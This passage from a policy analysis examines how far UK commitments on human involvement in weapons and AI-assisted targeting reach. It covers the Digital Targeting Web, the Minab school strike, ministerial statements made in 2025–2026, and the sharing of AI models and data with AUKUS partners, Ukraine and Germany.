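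Even after a force finds 3,000 targets, its ammunition is limited, and some of the radio signals it detected will come from decoys. Direction-finding equipment also becomes less accurate at long range, so Tollast and colleagues expect commanders to need a second sensor to confirm many targets, unless the targets are in remote, unpopulated areas. They conclude that people will have to make many of these decisions in several stages, and that this will limit how much faster targeting can get. They also warn that units which strike whatever they find may wear the enemy down without defeating it. Choosing which 50 of the 3,000 targets matter to the campaign is a human decision that serves a military purpose, and it becomes more important as the other steps get faster.

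The high rates would also change who decides. British ministers and senior commanders grew used to following individual strikes closely in the campaigns after 2001, when a planned operation might take weeks to prepare. Tollast and colleagues argue that this cannot continue with hundreds of strikes a day and unreliable communications. Middle-ranking or even junior officers would have to approve most strikes, and ministers would have to either accept more risk or set more precise limits in advance.

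Delegation of this kind does not reduce human involvement, and may improve it if the junior officer knows the ground better than a minister in London. But it separates the decision from the people who answer for it in Parliament. One official told the researchers that damage assessments now appear instantly on social media, leading to demands for accountability from ministers. Ministers may respond by tolerating less risk just when commanders need more freedom. Precise limits are then the best protection for both, because a minister who has written "no strikes within 200 metres of an occupied school" has made a decision that still applies when he cannot see the target.

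### Why the 2022 wording does not cover the web

The web falls outside the 2022 requirement because it is a decision-support system. Separate weapons carry out the attack, and these may be as simple as an artillery shell, which does not identify or select targets.

The ministry could therefore greatly reduce human involvement in targeting without breaching the letter of the requirement. Suppose that ten officers today spend half an hour examining each artillery target, and that in 2030 one officer approves a list of 60 targets every hour. The staff time spent on each target would fall from five hours to one minute. The guns and shells would be the same, and the requirement would apply to neither arrangement.

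Tollast and colleagues describe a case that goes further, in which a drone could investigate something a satellite has detected and instantly send the coordinates to an artillery unit. They write that there would then be "no human involvement in the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. A gun crew might still load and fire, but they would have only coordinates to go on. The satellite, drone and gun would together identify, select and attack the target, though none of them would do all three.

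The ministry could close this gap by treating such a combination as one weapon, which the wording does not clearly rule out. This would be sensible, because the effect on people near the target is the same whether the software is inside the missile or in a headquarters 50 km away. But a network that changes every few months and shares its sensors with allies is much harder to review than a missile, and officials would have to decide which parts of it count as one weapon.

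The law of armed conflict and the ministry's ethical principles for AI still apply, and the Challenge Book requires AI to operate within the legal framework for targeting. POST describes UK policy more broadly than the 2022 sentence does, as "meaningful human control" over "AI-enabled systems". If ministers formally adopted that scope, the commitment would cover the Digital Targeting Web, and someone would have to work out how much human involvement is appropriate for software that recommends 500 targets a day.

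### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. Some reports counted nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. Within the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 165 people, most of them children, according to Computer Weekly. Tollast and colleagues report more than 150 civilian deaths.

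The site had belonged to a naval base until 2016, so *The New York Times* and Amnesty International suggested that American forces had relied on information that was years out of date. Because a school is a fixed target, nobody had to strike it within minutes. It was apparently already on file, and staff are supposed to examine targets of that kind most thoroughly.

The staff had little time to check the targets. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that officials matched and checked sites in days, when this had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. They had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. A single team working round the clock for five days would have had about seven minutes for each. Several teams probably shared the work, so the real figure is unknown, but the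 check that failed was not difficult. A recent image of the site might well have shown that it was no longer a naval building.

Accounts of AI's part in this differ. Computer Weekly reports that American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude with Project Maven to help select targets in Iran. The head of US Central Command, Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data. Nobody has confirmed that AI picked out the school or, if it did, what people did then. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says that its product makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets. Tollast and colleagues note that reports have blamed human error. Drone Wars UK says supporters of AI in the Pentagon probably pushed for speed, but does not present this as a finding of the investigation.

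Human error and AI may both have played a part. An analyst may have failed to update a record years ago, software may have put the record on a list, and an officer may have approved the list without checking further. The approval matters most for the British debate. If people did approve the target, as Palantir's account implies, the children died even though there was a *human in the loop*. Over-trust in the software could have contributed, but so could haste.

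The Minab strike is weaker evidence about what British forces would do. The Pentagon had cut the offices responsible for protecting civilians, in favour of what it called "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Tollast and colleagues find it hard to separate the civilian toll in Iran from that decision. British forces work under different rules, but the researchers still think the strike should worry the Ministry of Defence, which has recently identified weaknesses in its own policies for limiting civilian harm.

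### Whether better data would protect civilians

The failure at Minab can also support an argument in favour of something like the web. If the information was out of date, a system that automatically compared every target with recent images and a current list of schools could have caught the mistake, and it would have run the check even when staff were short of time. Tollast and colleagues accept in theory that software that processes far more data about each target could make identification more certain, help staff choose a less destructive weapon and estimate civilian harm more accurately.

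Shared data could also prevent mistakes between allies. One country's staff may know that a building is full of refugees, while an ally whose system is not connected to theirs lists it as a legitimate target. A web that links the two would pass on the warning. Better information also gives commanders alternatives to bombing. If they know that an enemy headquarters is next to housing, they can jam its communications instead.

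But Tollast and colleagues call this vision "elusive", because it depends on safeguards that stay in place and improve as the systems change. Armed forces can build tools for protecting civilians into targeting software, but it is unclear when, or whether, they use them. There is little public evidence on how well checks were carried out in digital targeting in recent wars, so neither optimists nor critics can settle the matter with data.

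Faster targeting could increase civilian casualties even if it makes each strike less likely to go wrong, because the total also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets a week and 2 per cent of them turn out to be civilian, which makes two wrongful strikes. If new software halves the error rate to 1 per cent but the army now attacks 500 targets a week, five strikes go wrong. Unless the extra strikes shorten the war, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4 per cent to leave civilians no worse off. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties", but "inevitably" is too strong, because a large enough fall in the error rate would outweigh the extra strikes.

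## Have ministers loosened the commitment since 2025?

No minister appears to have withdrawn or rewritten the 2022 sentence. Since the Strategic Defence Review came out, some ministerial statements have repeated it, others have widened it or left it out, and in one interview a minister made it sound optional.

| Date | Who and where | Compared with the 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Luke Pollard, armed forces minister, in the Commons | Leaves it out and relies on the law |
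| 4 February 2026 | Pollard, written answer | Repeats it and extends it to targeting software |
| 23 April 2026 | Pollard, written answer | Repeats it in slightly firmer terms |
| Late May 2026 | Al Carns, armed forces minister, newspaper interview | Reinterprets it |
| 30 June 2026 | Defence Investment Plan | Leaves it out |
| 20 October 2026 | Uma Kumaran, for the Foreign Office, written answer | Leaves it out |
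| 30 November 2026 | Andy Burnham, Prime Minister, to a Commons committee | Concerns AI in general, not weapons |

### Pollard's three answers

Four weeks after the review came out, a Labour MP asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were adequate. Pollard replied that the UK would "always comply with the relevant regulatory framework and international humanitarian law", according to Westminster Brief, which republishes the official record. The MP then quoted the review's statement that competitors are unlikely to follow common ethical standards. Pollard said the UK would stick to its legal obligations and "the values of the society that we serve", even if adversaries used AI "in malign ways".

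Pollard did not mention human involvement. The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require a person to approve or supervise each attack, so a weapon might satisfy his answer without satisfying the 2022 sentence. Lord Fairfax had asked about that kind of weapon in 2023. But ministers leave things out of short spoken answers, and Pollard mentioned human involvement in both of his later answers.

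The first of these, on 4 February 2026, was about AI in targeting. Pollard wrote that "any system used in support of targeting requires context-appropriate human involvement", as Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) records. He added that nobody can delegate responsibility for decisions on the use of force to machines.

This commitment is much wider than the one made in 2022, which does not cover the Digital Targeting Web. "Any system used in support of targeting" clearly includes the web, along with any program that ranks targets for an officer. If the ministry applies Pollard's words as written, it will have to decide what involvement is appropriate for an officer who approves 60 artillery targets an hour, a question it could ignore under the 2022 wording.

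It is unclear whether anyone in the ministry took the answer as a change of policy. Pollard also wrote that AI does not reduce the need for "robust human judgement", yet a month later the ministry's targeting office was showing companies slides that read "automation by default, human by exception". A written answer is an official statement to Parliament, but it does not change the instructions that officers and engineers follow. The part about responsibility is also weaker than it sounds, because a commander can be responsible for a strike that he never examined.

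In April an MP asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to run fully autonomous lethal operations. Pollard replied that the department does not compel companies to do anything outside their contracts. The department also "explicitly rules out the development or use of autonomous capabilities" that lack context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026).

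"Rules out" is firmer than the 2022 statement that the UK has "no intention" of developing fully autonomous weapons. The word "use" also covers weapons the UK might buy. But Pollard kept the old condition, so what he ruled out still depends on what officials consider appropriate.

### What Carns said after the Riga summit

About five weeks later, Al Carns, who had succeeded Pollard as armed forces minister, spoke to a reporter after a drone industry summit in Riga. The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes him as saying that "there must be a human in the loop". But he also wanted forces to be able to remove that person "when required" because, he said, "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". He insisted that this was consistent with government policy and that the UK would stick to its rules.

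Carns was right about the written policy. Having a human in the loop means that a person approves each attack, and the UK has never promised that for every weapon. He first described a stricter rule than the real one, then made an exception that the policy already allowed, since the ministry had accepted in 2022 that people can exercise control by setting limits in advance.

The newspaper also misdescribed existing policy when it reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. British policy contains no such principle, and the Phalanx gun selects its own targets in automatic mode. Carns himself said that some British missiles, which he did not name, can already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them". If he described them accurately, the 2022 sentence applies to them, and the ministry must think that whatever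 people do before launch is enough to satisfy it.

Carns did change the reason for removing human involvement. In 2024 the ministry said the amount of involvement depended on the circumstances of each attack, so a commander should keep more control in a city than at sea. Carns's reason was the enemy's attitude to its own weapons, which is the same in both places. A commander who used that reason as the test could remove human involvement anywhere when fighting Russia.

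"When required" also differs in meaning from "appropriate". An officer judging what is appropriate has to consider the people near the target, but "required" in Carns's sentence seems to refer only to military need. The Financial Times wrote that he meant "exceptional circumstances", which would be a real limit, but this is the newspaper's paraphrase, and Carns gave no example of such circumstances.

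Forces can take the human out of the loop only if the weapon can attack without one, so his remark implies that the UK would have to buy drones with that ability and rely on orders to restrict its use. That is a legitimate approach, and the ministry defended it in 2024 when it objected to definitions based on what a machine *can* do. But inspecting the drone would no longer reveal whether a person approves its attacks.

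An interview with one minister does not change government policy, and Carns had some reason to want attention, since commentators were mentioning him as a long-shot challenger to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. This is potentially more important because it would clearly depart from the 2022 sentence, which says there "must" be involvement of some kind. But the report does not name those officials or explain whether they meant all involvement or only approval of each strike.

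A senior military official warned in a lecture in December that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine", but this warning describes the threat without proposing a rule. In February 2026 the government launched a review of the regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, which it said must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". The review could cover the rules on attacks, or it could deal mostly with rules such as those on where drones may fly and boats may sail, which the 2025 Strategic Defence Review had already proposed loosening.

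### A sentence that is not in the investment plan

The aviation website MiGFlug published *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) four days after the Defence Investment Plan came out. According to the article, the government disclosed in the plan that at least some future weapons would make targeting decisions without a human authorising each strike. The article said this "one sentence" might prove among the most consequential in modern British defence policy, but did not quote it.

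The plan contains no such sentence. It uses the word "human" for human resources and for "human optimisation and augmentation technology", but not for decisions about force. Three passages come closest to discussing those decisions. The UK Government wrote in the box on autonomy, "Speed is decisive." Elsewhere it promised that the Digital Targeting Web would create "choice and speed in deciding how to degrade or destroy an identified target", without saying who decides. It also praised Proteus, an uncrewed naval helicopter, for showing it can "perceive its environment, make decisions, and act independently". Proteus is meant for hunting submarines, patrolling and carrying supplies, and the passage does not mention it firing anything.

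The plan therefore cannot serve as official confirmation of what Carns said a month earlier. The claim about the plan may have come from the reaction to his interview, or from one of the news sites that MiGFlug lists as sources. Even if the sentence existed, it would not break the 2022 commitment, which has never required a person to authorise each strike. It would still have been news, because the government as a whole would have adopted the idea in a document backed by £298bn.

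The government called the AI policy frameworks promised in the plan "critical to securing and maintaining the trust and support" of its own people, the government and society. It thus gave public trust as the main reason for the rules and did not mention protecting civilians. Ministers who hold that view might still write strict rules, but they could also relax them if the public seemed not to mind.

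### Statements under Burnham

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and the defence secretary also changed (Thomas, 2026, *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*). Cole and Wilkinson argue that the new government has "doubled down" on military AI through partnerships with Ukraine and the United States. They want the government to add safeguards, including mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

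The new government has made few statements about human involvement in weapons. In October a Conservative MP asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office that the UK promotes the "safe, legal and ethical" development and use of the technology (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She listed a UN resolution the UK had co-sponsored, an international process on responsible military AI, and work with NATO. She did not mention human involvement or any rule the UK would like other countries to accept.

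The question covered all military AI, so Kumaran had no particular need to discuss weapons. But Kumaran missed an opportunity to repeat what the UK had told the UN in 2024, that "no state should develop or deploy" weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. If the government still held that view, one line would have been enough to show it.

A month later, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was concerned that the most advanced AI models might soon improve themselves without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), does not mention weapons.

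Taken literally, his principle would be far stricter than the 2022 sentence, because he asked for "control" rather than "involvement", and "always" rather than when appropriate. One of the four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Nobody can step in once jamming has cut the link to a drone, even if a pilot chose its target seconds earlier. If the principle applies to weapons, it would rule out much of what Carns wanted and some of what British forces already have.

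The first reading is much more likely, but Burnham may have to confirm it. He plans to put the principle at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and other governments could reasonably ask whether Britain means "always" when it is buying autonomous weapons.

### Would slower forces lose?

Carns's argument about adversaries combines a military claim with a claim about obligation. The military claim is that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not. According to MiGFlug, supporters of this claim argue that a drone that has to "phone home before every shot" loses when targets move fast and the enemy jams communications.

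The argument assumes that Britain's adversaries will use weapons without human involvement. The V2U drones without control equipment and the attack in Zaporizhzhia support this fairly well for Russia, although the Financial Times notes that the human role in another Russian drone, the Lancet, is unclear. Ukraine has done this too. According to the newspaper, Ukraine's Saker Scout drone searches for and strikes infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. This supports Carns's case in one respect, because it suggests that armies remove people under the pressure of war and not only because they lack scruples.

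Speed matters most when machines attack machines. Suppose 20 attack drones appear 2 km from a British position, flying at 20 metres a second, so that they arrive in 100 seconds. If a person needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, one operator can approve ten, and the other ten drones get through. Software could fire as fast as the guns allow. It might hit a friendly aircraft, but the drones carry no people, and a commander can judge that risk before switching the system on. The 2022 policy already permits a defence like this, so using one does not require loosening the policy.

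The claim is much weaker for attacks on lorries, guns and soldiers. A British officer deciding whether to strike a Russian lorry has until it drives away. A Russian drone operating with no pilot elsewhere on the front does not shorten that time.

A better version of the argument concerns how many drones each side can launch. If Russia does not need a pilot for each drone, it can launch as many as its factories produce, while the British Army can launch only as many as its several hundred operators can handle. Over a few weeks, the side making more attacks might destroy the other's artillery and supplies first. Britain could respond with more operators, cable-guided drones and artillery, but these would take time and money, and none would remove the problem entirely.

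The benefit of launching more drones depends on how often they hit a worthwhile target. In a hypothetical example, one side launches 1,000 pilotless drones a day and 10 per cent succeed, destroying 100 targets. The other side destroys as many with 200 piloted drones, half of which succeed. Better software would favour the first side, but removing the pilot can't be counted as an advantage until someone has measured what the software hits.

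An incident three weeks before the Riga summit shows how serious a targeting mistake could be. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones struck an oil facility in Latvia, a member of NATO. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that, under one theory within the Latvian military, the drones had been sent to attack a Russian oil facility but locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, perhaps because of jamming.

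This is only a theory, and ordinary navigation failure could also explain the strike. If the theory is correct, software meant to help drones survive jamming led them to attack a friendly country. British troops in Estonia are close to the Russian border, where a similar error could hit an ally or start a fight that nobody had ordered. Having a person check targets there serves a military purpose as well as protecting civilians.

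The Financial Times described Carns's remarks as part of a "growing debate" in NATO about whether Western armed forces must relax their ethical constraints to compete. It did not name the governments on either side, so its report is evidence that allies are discussing the question, but not that any of them has changed its rules. Kumaran answered in October that the UK was working with NATO on "responsible use", a phrase that both sides of the debate could accept.

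### Does an enemy's conduct change Britain's duties?

The legal position is clearer than the military one. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's attacks on civilians do not release the other side from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Even if Russia sends drones into a city without checking what they will hit, Britain must still check what its own drones will hit.

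The UK reserved a narrow exception when it ratified the treaty in 1998. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, the UK claims the right to respond with measures the treaty would otherwise forbid, solely to make the enemy stop. It must first give a formal warning, and the decision must be made at the highest level of government. This exception would not help Carns, because he was talking about the need to keep up with the enemy's choice of technology, not about attacks on civilians.

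No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so an enemy that removes humans from targeting decisions may not be breaking the law. Britain has no specific ban of its own on doing so either, according to international lawyers cited by the Financial Times. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that removing humans could still put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. Foreseeability is the most practical of these concerns, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether the attack is lawful.

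Carns's position is strongest if the 2022 commitment asks for more than the law does. The UK would then be free to drop the extra part, and it might have good reason to. If the law already protects civilians adequately, a stricter British policy could lead to more soldiers' deaths without saving anyone else. The enemy's behaviour would also matter, because restraint puts British forces at a greater disadvantage when the enemy doesn't exercise it too.

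Critics reply that the law already requires human control. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School made this case at a Westminster roundtable after the 2025 review, according to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations. She argued that machines lack the judgement to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that "without meaningful human control, these systems cannot meet existing legal standards". If she is right, a minister who removes that control would put Britain in breach of the law regardless of what Russia does.

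The Stop Killer Robots campaign co-hosted the roundtable, so nobody there seems to have made the strongest opposing case. Docherty's argument is very persuasive for a weapon that searches a town, where somebody has to weigh a military gain against civilian lives that the software may not detect. It is less persuasive for a five-minute search of a field that a commander has just watched. The commander can weigh the likely harm before launch, and the software then only has to recognise a tank.

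So the law probably requires more human judgement when more civilians are present and there is more uncertainty, which is close to how the ministry explained "context-appropriate" in 2024. In that explanation, the enemy's conduct is part of the threat and only one of several factors, but Carns gave it as the only reason.

The panellists in Westminster agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. By that standard, meaningful control could be missing even under Carns's normal arrangement, which keeps a human in the loop, and not only under his exception.

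## Does work with AUKUS partners and other allies import a different standard?

Ministers can make promises only about British forces, but those forces increasingly share targeting software and data with other countries. A British drone might run a recognition model that an American company trained on Australian images, and a British gun might fire at a target detected by an ally's aircraft. The main arrangement for this sharing is AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, the UK and the US formed in 2021. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines for Australia. Pillar II develops other advanced technology, and autonomous systems are one of its six priorities, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024).

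### From tracking vehicles to firing a torpedo

The AUKUS partners held their first AI and autonomy trial in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire. More than 70 military staff, officials and contractors took part, Breaking Defense reported. Drones and ground vehicles worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time. Janes lists two types of drone, a Viking ground robot and several armoured vehicles, including an Eastern Bloc troop carrier that presumably served as a target. The three countries retrained their jointly developed recognition models during flights as the mission changed, according to the UK government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023).

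The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described the Upavon mission as surveillance and reconnaissance, so nobody had to decide whether to attack. The governments called the trial a success but do not seem to have published how many targets the models missed or what the operators could change during a flight.

The next trial, TORVICE, tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic warfare, laser attacks and disrupted navigation. It ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at Cultana in South Australia. Janes (2024) reported that Britain sent two Vikings and the US sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with autonomy software, while Australia supplied the interference. The UK government said the aim was to find and fix weaknesses in the vehicles and their sensors. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) reports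 a successful demonstration but gives no figures. The partners do not seem to have disclosed what a vehicle did when it lost contact with its operator, which would be the most useful result for human control.

The partners' trials first included a decision to attack in 2024, at an American-led exercise called Project Convergence. The partners ran several AI algorithms in sequence to help find targets and support decisions. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, the results went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" provided human oversight before an Australian drone carried out a simulated strike. This looks like a *human in the loop*, although "oversight" could mean anything from approving the strike to watching a screen. The account does not give the officer's nationality, which matters if the three countries apply different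 rules.

The UK government said of the same work that AUKUS ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control". This combines two phrases the UK favours without clarifying either. The division of work was clearer in an activity that year at the US Marine Corps base in Quantico, although no British role was reported. One drone found a possible target, another confirmed it, and a commander on the ground ordered its destruction, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024).

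The three navies have practised operating uncrewed vessels together in a series of exercises called Maritime Big Play, including one off Jervis Bay in Australia in late 2024. These exercises have mostly focused on sharing data and controlling one another's vehicles, and offer little evidence about who would authorise an attack.

In September 2026 Britain and the US launched a live heavyweight torpedo in UK waters from Excalibur, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine built in Plymouth, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). The US and Australia had developed the torpedo, which can sink ships and deep-diving submarines. Neither Britain nor the US had launched one from an uncrewed underwater vessel before.

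The government's description of the firing leaves out what a person controlled. Someone may have ordered the launch over a communications link or programmed it in advance. Either would be reasonable on a test range, where the main question is whether the vessel can launch the weapon at all, but the difference would matter much more in a war. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged drone can lose contact with its operators without any jamming. They would have to authorise the launch before the drone left, or make it come up to receive the order, which might reveal its position.

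### Three countries, one flexible word

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is as flexible as in the British wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an American government paper explaining that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. People can also exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

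On a close reading, the British sentence requires slightly more. It requires human *involvement*, whereas the American one requires a design that *allows* human judgement, and an army could use such a design without exercising much judgement. But the U.S. Department of Defense directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, so the difference is probably small in practice.

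The bigger difference is that the US has defined autonomous weapons. Its directive classifies them by what they can do once activated, much as the Lords committee proposed for the UK, and the Congressional Research Service notes that people also call this "full autonomy". The US does not prohibit such weapons. If both countries bought the drone that searches 25 square kilometres for lorries, the Pentagon would class it as autonomous and put it through a special review, while British ministers could still say that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons.

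The American rules are also more specific. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. If its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but Congress must then be told. So the US permits more than the UK appears to, but requires more paperwork and testing.

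Australia has not published an equivalent sentence. Its military AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to principles based on values, and "proportionate controls". An unofficial article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, argues that published doctrine still does not set the standard a commander should apply to a target recommended by AI. The article calls Australia's position at the UN permissive and close to that of its AUKUS partners. Australia was not among the 42 states that issued a joint statement at the UN in September 2025 in favour of "meaningful human control".

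### The American rule may be changing

The Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's update of 26 March 2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new revision within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version seems to have become public since then. The defence secretary must notify congressional committees of any change within 30 days, but this does not guarantee that allies or the public will see it promptly.

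The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives reasons to expect either a looser directive or a tighter one. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action. A weapon that searches without a link would have difficulty meeting that definition in flight. The directive will now be reviewed every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it previously had no fixed revision cycle. An ally that checks its own policy against the American one may therefore have to repeat the comparison every year.

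A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the US defence secretary in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in countries that host American forces, and that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. He asked whether the US briefs allies on autonomous weapons that it keeps in their territory or moves through it. The question applies to Britain, which hosts American air bases, and the 2022 British policy does not answer it.

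Congress might push the other way. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal duty and partly define it. Systems would have to let operators supervise and intervene, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

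If something like the Senate text became law, the US would have a stricter standard than the UK, and adopting it would tighten British practice. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so there could be too few staff to carry out the testing the law would require.

### Whose rules apply to a shared model?

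Under the AUKUS programme that ran the trials, the partners can combine any country's data, models, algorithms and platforms, an American official told Inside Unmanned Systems. Suppose an American company trains a model to recognise military lorries, partly on Australian images. The UK installs it in a drone that searches for targets, the company later updates it, and a British commander in Estonia sends the drone out. Different rules apply at each step:

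| Step | Whose policy applies | Legal check |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | American policy, if it is for an American weapon | No British weapon to review yet |
| The UK puts it in a drone | The UK's 2022 policy and its internal AI rules | The UK must review the weapon |
| The company updates it | The American retesting rule, but only for American weapons | The UK must decide whether to review it again |
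| The commander sends the drone | The UK's 2022 policy and British rules of engagement | The UK must comply with the law of armed conflict |

Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires the British review in the second row, also binds Australia but not the US. The US reviews new weapons under its own policy, but American approval cannot fulfil the UK's duty to review them. American tests can still provide evidence for a British review if the UK can see the results and the test conditions resemble those in which it will use the weapon.

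A foreign standard could enter most easily through the update in the third row, because the drone looks the same afterwards. In a hypothetical example, the first version of the model mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries in Estonia for military ones. The company then retrains the model for the Pacific, which improves its average accuracy but raises its error rate on civilian lorries in Estonia to 4 per cent. British testers using 100 pictures of these lorries would find about one mistake before the update and four after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 pictures they would find about 10 and 40, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

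Running a model on 1,000 stored pictures takes only minutes, but the UK would need its own pictures, notice of every update, and somebody with the authority to reject an update. Retraining models in flight, as the teams at Upavon did, would leave that person little time to act. The Cove's article also proposes a safeguard: a new legal review whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model in a targeting system. A full review for every minor change would probably be unworkable, but an automatic test with a pass mark could show which changes need one.

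A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to an ally's needs. On 27 February 2026 the American government terminated its contract with Anthropic, whose model Claude had reportedly been used in American targeting work, and the dispute then went through two courts. An ally that had tested a targeting system with one company's model could find a few months later that the system used a different model.

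### When one ally finds the target and another strikes

If an American aircraft spots the lorry and a British artillery battery destroys it, the UK is responsible for the attack, so the British commander has the duty to check the target. He may rely on American information, but the American identification would not excuse him if he had reason to doubt it. As in the Digital Targeting Web, the 2022 requirement does not cover the shell.

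If a British drone finds the lorry and an American aircraft strikes it, British weapons policy is even less relevant, because Britain has not used a weapon. American rules govern the strike. Under international law, a state can still be responsible for knowingly helping another to act unlawfully, so the UK could be responsible for passing on a target if it knew that the attack would be illegal. It would be much harder to hold the UK responsible for passing on a target it had misidentified, such as a bus that its software had labelled a troop carrier.

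The Cove's article describes a case, possibly invented, in which an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from a partner's model and asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The model gives a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's intelligence staff have watched the target for 16 hours, but the commander has never met them. He has 90 seconds to decide, and his lawyer has 30 seconds to advise him.

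The partner's staff worked on that strike for 16 hours, 640 times as long as the 90 seconds the commander has to decide. But most of the human involvement came from people who answer to another government, and the commander cannot judge in 90 seconds how well they did their work. A British minister could truthfully say that there had been plenty of human involvement in the strike, but would find it harder to show that much of it came from British officers.

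Each side may also assume that the other has done the checking. The partner's analysts may think they are making a recommendation that somebody else will examine, while the commander may see it as the finished product of 16 hours' work. The article suggests having a second person approve targets that come from a partner, and asking the lawyer whether Australian rules permit the strike, whatever standard the partner's tool reflects. Both measures would suit British forces, but they would take up some of the 90 seconds.

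### New agreements with Ukraine, the US and Germany

On 24 August 2026 Andy Burnham signed an agreement that made the UK the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. According to Cole and Wilkinson, British forces can use Ukrainian battlefield data to train their military AI, and Ukraine gets help from British AI research and industry. The agreement does not require Britain to adopt Ukraine's rules on when a drone may attack.

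Training data can carry some of those rules anyway, because people label it. Both armies in Ukraine move soldiers in ordinary cars, vans and pickups. A Ukrainian labeller who marks a muddy van near the front as military is probably right. A model trained on thousands of such labels may treat muddy vans as targets, including on an Estonian farm road in the first week of a war, when families are still leaving. British engineers could relabel the pictures or add their own, but they would first have to know how the Ukrainians decided what to label as military.

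The agreement with the US is at an earlier stage. On 22 September Burnham announced the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership between the British Taskforce RAID and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Its stated aims include protecting sea lanes and airspace and speeding up "trusted, interoperable capabilities". The announcement does not set out how the partners will decide which capabilities to trust. Because Taskforce RAID works in short sprints, shared software could reach British forces before either government has settled whose tests it must pass.

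The planned work with Germany is more about equipment. In the Trinity House Agreement of October 2024, the two countries committed to developing a long-range strike weapon and cooperating on drones, including drones that fly with crewed fighters. A long-range missile aimed at a fixed site does not need to choose its own target, but the drones might. Germany and France have proposed at the UN that states outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. This is close to Britain's stated position, so there is less reason to expect cooperation with Germany to loosen it.

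Sharing weapons can also weaken the supplier's control over how they are used. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the American directive allows autonomous weapons to be transferred abroad, after which the US no longer has exclusive control of them. British exports would raise the same problem, since a British promise about human involvement does not bind the buyer.

### Do allies drift towards the loosest rule?

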